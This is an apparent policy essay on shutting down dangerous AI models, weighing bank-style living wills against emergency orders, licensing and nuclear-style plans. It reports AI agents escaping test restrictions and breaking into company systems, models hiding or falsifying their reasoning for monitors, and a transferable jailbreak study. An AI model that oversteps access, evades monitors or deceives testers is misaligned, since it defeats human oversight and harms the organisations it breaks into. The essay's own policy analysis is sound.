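An AI plan should have public and confidential sections, as the Federal Reserve (2025) requires of bank plans, but the public section would need to be more useful to customers. It should state which functions the plan covers, how much notice the reserve can fund, and when the provider last ran each test and how long it took, none of which would help someone steal a model.

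The provider should keep secret where it stores the weights, who holds the keys, how its filters work, and which system sends the stop command. A list of hospitals without a working backup should also stay confidential, because an extortionist could use it to choose whom to threaten.

If the authority announced that a provider had failed a test of restarting its model, customers might leave and lenders might withdraw, which could cause the failure the plan was meant to handle. If it said nothing, hospitals would go on relying on a plan that did not work. The authority could tell critical customers at once, in confidence, and publish the result after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, whether or not the provider had fixed the problem. Some customers would probably leak the news, so the provider would have a strong incentive to start fixing the problem immediately.

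## Where the comparison with banks fails

A plan could pass all four of those tests and still be the wrong tool, because bank resolution makes two assumptions that don't always hold for AI. It assumes that outsiders are better off if a failed firm's services continue, and that closing the firm ends any harm it was doing.

### When the service is the hazard

A bridge company that keeps a failed AI provider's model running may be running a model that endangers people, whereas a bridge bank harms nobody by continuing to pay out deposits.

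Suppose ten hospitals use a frontier model to draft discharge summaries for a total of 1,200 patients a day. They also use it to analyse the genes of bacteria in resistant infections and choose antibiotics. Testers then discover that the model can guide an amateur through making a deadly pathogen. The developer can't remove this ability without spoiling the antibiotic advice, because both draw on the same knowledge of microbes.

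An older, weaker model that the hospitals have already tested could take over the summaries. If it makes a serious error in 3% of drafts instead of 1%, doctors have 24 more bad drafts to catch each day. Spending two extra minutes on every draft would take them a total of 40 hours a day, compared with 300 extra hours to write every summary by hand. But the weaker model can't take over the antibiotic advice because it lacks knowledge of microbes, which is also why it is safe. Patients who would have relied on that advice would need a specialist and perhaps a laboratory test that takes two days.

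The developer might want to keep the stronger model running for the hospitals alone. Suppose that losing it without a fallback would cause one extra death a week, or about 13 over the 88 days the hospitals need, and that an attack with the pathogen would kill 100,000 people. Keeping the model on would, on average, cause more deaths than it prevented if it raised the chance of an attack by more than 13 in 100,000, or about 1 in 7,700. If the fallback prevented nine in ten of the hospital deaths, that threshold would drop to 1 in 77,000. Nobody can measure risks that small, but a better fallback leaves less reason to keep a dangerous model running. Officials can therefore order a shutdown more easily when hospitals are well prepared.

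Banking has faced this conflict too. In July 1991 regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which was involved in fraud and money laundering on a huge scale. Depositors lost access to their money overnight. The council of Scotland's Western Isles had about £23 million there. The regulators thought letting the bank carry on would be worse.

A living will can handle such cases if it protects functions rather than models. It would guarantee the hospitals usable summaries from whichever model is safe. It should also list any function with no safe substitute, such as the antibiotic advice, so that the hospitals keep enough specialists on staff.

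### Harm in minutes

Officials can use a weekend to find a buyer for a failed bank because customers can withdraw little before Monday. Software, however, can do harm throughout the weekend. Suppose 1,000 AI agents each try one stolen password every ten seconds. They would make 6,000 attempts in the first minute, 180,000 in the half hour it might take to get the right officials on a call, and more than 17 million over a 48-hour weekend.

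Stopping the software may not undo the harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update after 78 minutes, but the update had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, and some hospitals postponed operations.

An authority therefore has to settle in advance several questions that bank regulators can leave until the weekend.

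| Decision | In a bank resolution | In a fast AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to step in | Officials decide over hours or days | A preset signal starts a pause, and a named person confirms or lifts it |
| Which users lose service | Officials decide over the weekend | The developer follows a list it wrote beforehand |
| What replaces the service | Officials negotiate with buyers | Users switch to a backup that is already connected |
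| Who pays | Officials divide the losses later | The same |
| Whether the service returns | The buyer or receiver decides | Independent testers advise, without a deadline |

*WHO CAN SAY NO?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points to stock exchanges, which stop trading when prices fall by an amount fixed in advance, so that nobody has to make the decision in a panic. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped prices recover. But a badly designed trigger can make things worse. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and dropped it within four days, after traders apparently rushed to sell before it took effect. An AI trigger that cut off hospitals whenever a filter reported something odd would probably be dropped about as quickly.

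Pausing only part of a service reduces that problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a Salesforce product that can halt a single request, session, agent or entire customer account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. An authority could let software stop one agent automatically but require a person to approve stopping a whole model.

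Speed is arguably the lesser problem, because developers may not recognise the danger for weeks, and a one-minute stop command is of little use until they do. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped a message board the agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. Congressman Ted Lieu writes in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days.

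### Weights that nobody can recall

A receiver can close a bank and disconnect it from the payment system, but can't recall model weights that a thief has copied or a developer has published. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that once the weights are public, there is no company in which to station a supervisor.

Even if nobody steals the weights, other developers will probably reproduce the ability, and some of them will publish their weights. Withdrawing a closed model therefore keeps its ability out of general circulation for roughly:

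containment left = lag of open models − time since the closed model's release

Suppose the best open models are three months behind closed ones in most abilities and six months behind in hacking, and a developer finds a dangerous ability in its closed model two months after release. Withdrawing the model would contain most abilities for one more month, which is less time than the hospital needs to switch, and hacking for four. The real lag is hard to know, since an open model can match a closed one's average score without matching its most dangerous skill. Withdrawal might also lengthen the lag, because rivals could no longer train on the closed model's answers.

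How much a few months would help depends on the threat. Software companies could use four months to find and fix many of the flaws the model might exploit. A month would do little against a pathogen, because making and distributing a vaccine takes longer. Before imposing an 88-day gap on the hospital, an authority should therefore ask what defenders could finish in the time left.

Open models also make a living will easier to carry out. Several companies can host the same weights, so if one fails, the hospital can move to another without rewriting its prompts or checking a different model's drafts. It still has to test the connection, but that should take days rather than months. Verint's main replacement for its retired Claude model was an open one. A hospital with its own machines could run the model itself. By contrast, NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a note for British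 businesses, warns that hosting a closed model in the UK does not stop its owner from shutting it down.

The same independence makes a dangerous open model harder to remove from hospitals. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a public registry of open models that have passed safety tests. US businesses could deploy only registered models and would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. Hospitals and cloud companies would most likely comply, and the regulator could tell them when it removed a model, but attackers would ignore the registry.

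Controls on chips might hinder some attackers. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips stop working without a valid "operating license". A thief with stolen weights would then need a licensed chip or an old one. The millions of chips already in use have no such lock, so the proposal could help only slowly.

### When the next provider has the same fault

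A hospital connects a second provider in case the first one fails. This works well for insolvency, but a safety flaw may affect both.

Suppose each of two providers has a 2% chance per year of having to withdraw its models. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both do so in the same year is 0.02², or 0.04%. If half of each provider's risk comes from flaws they share, the chance is about 1%, or 25 times higher. A hospital that relied on one provider and kept the other as a backup would then find the backup unavailable in about half of the years when it was needed.

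Some flaws carry over from one model to another. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used open models to find strings of text that defeat a model's safeguards, then tried the strings on commercial models. Their best combination got harmful answers to 87% of test requests from GPT-3.5 and 47% from GPT-4, but only 2% from Claude 2. The models are old, but the spread means that when an authority finds a flaw in one provider's model, it can't assume either that all providers share the flaw or that the next one is safe from it.

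Providers can also share faulty software. In November 2025 the security company Oligo reported that programmers had copied the same unsafe code from Meta's serving software into several other widely used programs, including one from Nvidia. An attacker who learned to exploit one of them would have found the others easier to exploit.

Providers in the same country are also subject to the same government. After the US restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026, a British hospital that used one company as a backup for the other could have had trouble with both.

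France's nuclear reactors follow a few standard designs, so a single fault can affect many of them. After inspectors found cracks in the pipes of one reactor in late 2021, the state-owned electricity company EDF shut down a dozen reactors to check or repair their pipes. With other reactors closed for maintenance, more than half of the country's 56 were offline in late August 2022, and France imported more electricity than it exported that year for the first time in over four decades.

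Banks, like AI providers, share weaknesses, which is why resolving one bank does not stop a panic. But an AI developer may be able to block a newly discovered attack within days, while a bank cannot quickly replace bonds that have lost value. If a filter can reduce the danger enough, a hospital that uses the service may be safer staying with a provider that has fixed the flaw than moving to one that has not looked for it.

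Before moving anyone, the authority should therefore run the same attack on the other providers' models. If the attack works on all of them, the authority could move critical users to older software or to staff, and a hospital's continuity plan should include at least one option that uses no frontier model. Competitors would need to trust each other to run this test, because details of the attack are dangerous. Roll Call reports that researchers at Amazon found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June order, so companies can find faults in each other's models, but it would be better if they had an agreed way to share them.

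### What capital cannot repair

The largest international banks must fund at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets with *loss-absorbing capital*, which is shares and long-term debt that authorities can wipe out or convert into new shares. If a bank with $30 billion of this capital loses $20 billion, investors bear the loss and depositors keep their money. More money repairs the harm because the harm is a shortage of money.

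Money can compensate the victims of an attack, but it can't bring back the dead or make stolen information secret again. Nuclear plants in the United States still need containment buildings and emergency pumps, even though operators must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site and the industry jointly covers further claims up to about $16 billion.

AI contracts often leave even the financial losses with customers. NEPIC quotes terms that let Anthropic suspend its services if the law prohibits them, with no liability for what the suspension costs a customer. If a government order led to a suspension and a hospital hired four extra doctors as a result, the hospital would probably have to pay for them itself, however much money Anthropic had.

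Still, capital can prevent some harm. Shareholders who expect to lose everything after a disaster have a reason to demand more safety testing, provided the law makes the company liable. But a company can't lose more than it owns. A developer with $130 billion would lose the same amount in a $200 billion disaster as in a $2 trillion one, so its owners have too little reason to prevent the larger one. For the worst cases, an authority needs rules about what the company may do, in addition to liability.

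### Dangerous models that nobody has bought

An AI model may be dangerous before it has any customers, whereas a bank with no depositors or trading partners can do little damage.

In November 2026 more than two dozen people told Axios about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI over unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, but neither company denied in its response that such models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its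 releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model so it could improve security.

A living will is of little use when the company is solvent and the model has no outside users, because there is no critical function to protect. Yet the model may already be able to act outside the company. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

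An unreleased model has no customers, so a company can more easily switch it off without cutting off a hospital. That advantage may not last. Mills describes a proposal to keep the most powerful models inside the companies and give outsiders access only through products for business, science, mathematics and other fields. A hospital could then depend on a model it can't name or test. If companies do this, their living wills should list the hidden models behind their products.

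The companies themselves may also come to rely on these models. If an unreleased model writes most of a company's code or helps to monitor its other models, the company has a strong reason to delay shutting it down. The company's shutdown plan should show how engineers would keep the services it offers the public secure without that model.

### Emergency powers

According to an analysis in Lawfare, the US government probably based its June order against Anthropic's models on export law, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a company immediately by letter, without public consultation. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for when to use it. Export law is a crude tool for safety because it depends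 on who receives the technology rather than on what the model can do.

Lawmakers want to replace this improvisation, but their bills have gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill's sponsors cite the Hugging Face break-in to justify it, but Broadband Breakfast suggests that the bill might not have covered that incident, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. An updated version of the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill on AI oversight, would widen incident reporting and add penalties for near misses, according to Bureau of AI. Reports of near misses could warn officials about an unreleased model before it harmed anyone.

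California could act sooner. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom, who vetoed the shutdown requirement in 2024, ordered state agencies in September 2026 to revive the idea. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the resulting recommendations from January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026). The recommendations would also let the state cap the use of AI to design successor AI systems. The cap would cover work that a company could continue internally after its public service was shut down.

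Critics worry that attackers would target a compulsory stop mechanism. A CyberScoop commentary compares the mechanism to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency designed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip within about a year. The comparison is imperfect, but an attacker who could send a false stop command might cut hundreds of hospitals off from the model at once. The developer should require two people to approve any stop that affects critical users, and those users still need a tested backup in case someone stops the model by mistake.

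Emergency powers are much better suited than resolution to handling a dangerous model, because officials can use them against a solvent company. But they cover only stopping the model. They also depend on someone telling the government about the danger, and for an unreleased model that is usually the company.

### Licensing

A licence could prevent some emergencies by requiring approval before a company uses a dangerous model. Thomas proposes an industry body like the one that polices American stockbrokers, supervised by a government agency. Developers above a threshold would have to join, and their models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if only the developer's own staff would use them. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board, and developers could appeal against the body's rulings to the supervising agency and then to court.

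In July 2026, the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Thomas accepts that Congress could give a government regulator the same powers, but doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn the $1 million a year that good AI engineers are paid.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would put an independent team inside each laboratory with the power to stop it from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. A shared industry fund would pay the team, so that no company paid its own supervisor. The team could intervene earlier than a rule about deployment would allow, since a model in training can already cause trouble.

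A licensing law also has to define who needs a licence. Thomas would begin with models trained using at least 10²⁶ operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues against such thresholds because training compute is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI's small o1-mini model, for example, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. The paper proposes instead to regulate any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research or computing each year. Bank living wills also apply to the whole firm. A spending rule would cover a company that keeps its best model secret, but it could miss a small company that buys dangerous weights.

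A deeper weakness of licensing is that it depends on tests, and a model could deceive its testers and get a licence it should not have. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher said of models smarter than people, "They will in fact be able to trick us successfully." The authority would therefore still need the emergency power, and hospitals would still need their backups.

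### Lessons from nuclear plants

Nuclear regulation combines these tools. American regulators license a plant to run at full power only if they are reasonably sure that the operator and local authorities can protect the public in an accident. The operator's emergency plan sorts accidents into four levels of severity, each with its own signals and responses. Once the instruments show that a level applies, staff have 15 minutes to declare it and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. The operator and these authorities rehearse together every two years.

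An AI developer could have similar levels. At the lowest level, an agent tries to leave its test environment and fails, and the developer informs the authority. At the next, the agent gets out but engineers stop it, and the authority warns other developers. At a higher level, the developer loses control of an agent or finds that attackers are using the model, so it immediately stops the model and tells critical users to switch. The hospital would know in advance what to do after each announcement, even if it didn't understand the technical fault.

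But AI lacks some of what makes nuclear planning work. A plant's staff can measure temperature and radiation, and they know the most urgent danger lies within about ten miles. No instrument measures whether a model is deceiving its testers, and a cyberattack can reach any country. Developers would have to use rougher signals, such as unexpected network traffic, and accept false alarms at the lower levels.

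Electricity grids keep enough spare capacity to cover the sudden loss of their largest power station, which makes it easier for a regulator to close a nuclear plant. No rule requires AI providers to keep such a margin. Without one, an official deciding whether to shut down a widely used model may have to choose between leaving a harmful model running and harming the people who depend on it.

The operator of Shoreham, a nuclear plant on Long Island, left emergency planning too late. In 1983, with construction nearly complete, the county government decided that it could not safely evacuate the area and refused to take part in the plan. The plant cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial operation. An AI developer could face a similar dispute if it waits until hospitals depend on its model before planning how they would manage without it. Unlike Shoreham, the model would already be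 in operation.

| Tool | When it takes effect | Does it reach unreleased models? | Does it keep users supplied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living will | When a provider fails or closes a service | Rarely | Yes, if a safe service is available |
| Emergency order | When officials learn of a danger | Only if the law covers them | No |
| Licence | Before training, internal use or release | Yes, if the law covers internal use | Only if the licence requires it |
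| Nuclear-style emergency plan | Within minutes of an agreed signal | Yes, if the developer must include them | It tells users when to switch |

Licensing and emergency powers should replace the living will for an unreleased model with no users, but complement it for a model that hospitals use. Nuclear operators have to prepare for an accident and set money aside to dismantle the plant, under separate rules. An AI law could likewise keep emergency preparation separate from wind-down planning.

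If the plans conflict, the order to stop a dangerous model should take priority. The living will would still determine which backup each hospital uses and who pays for the extra capacity. If the living will covers only how to keep the original model running, the receiver should not follow it.
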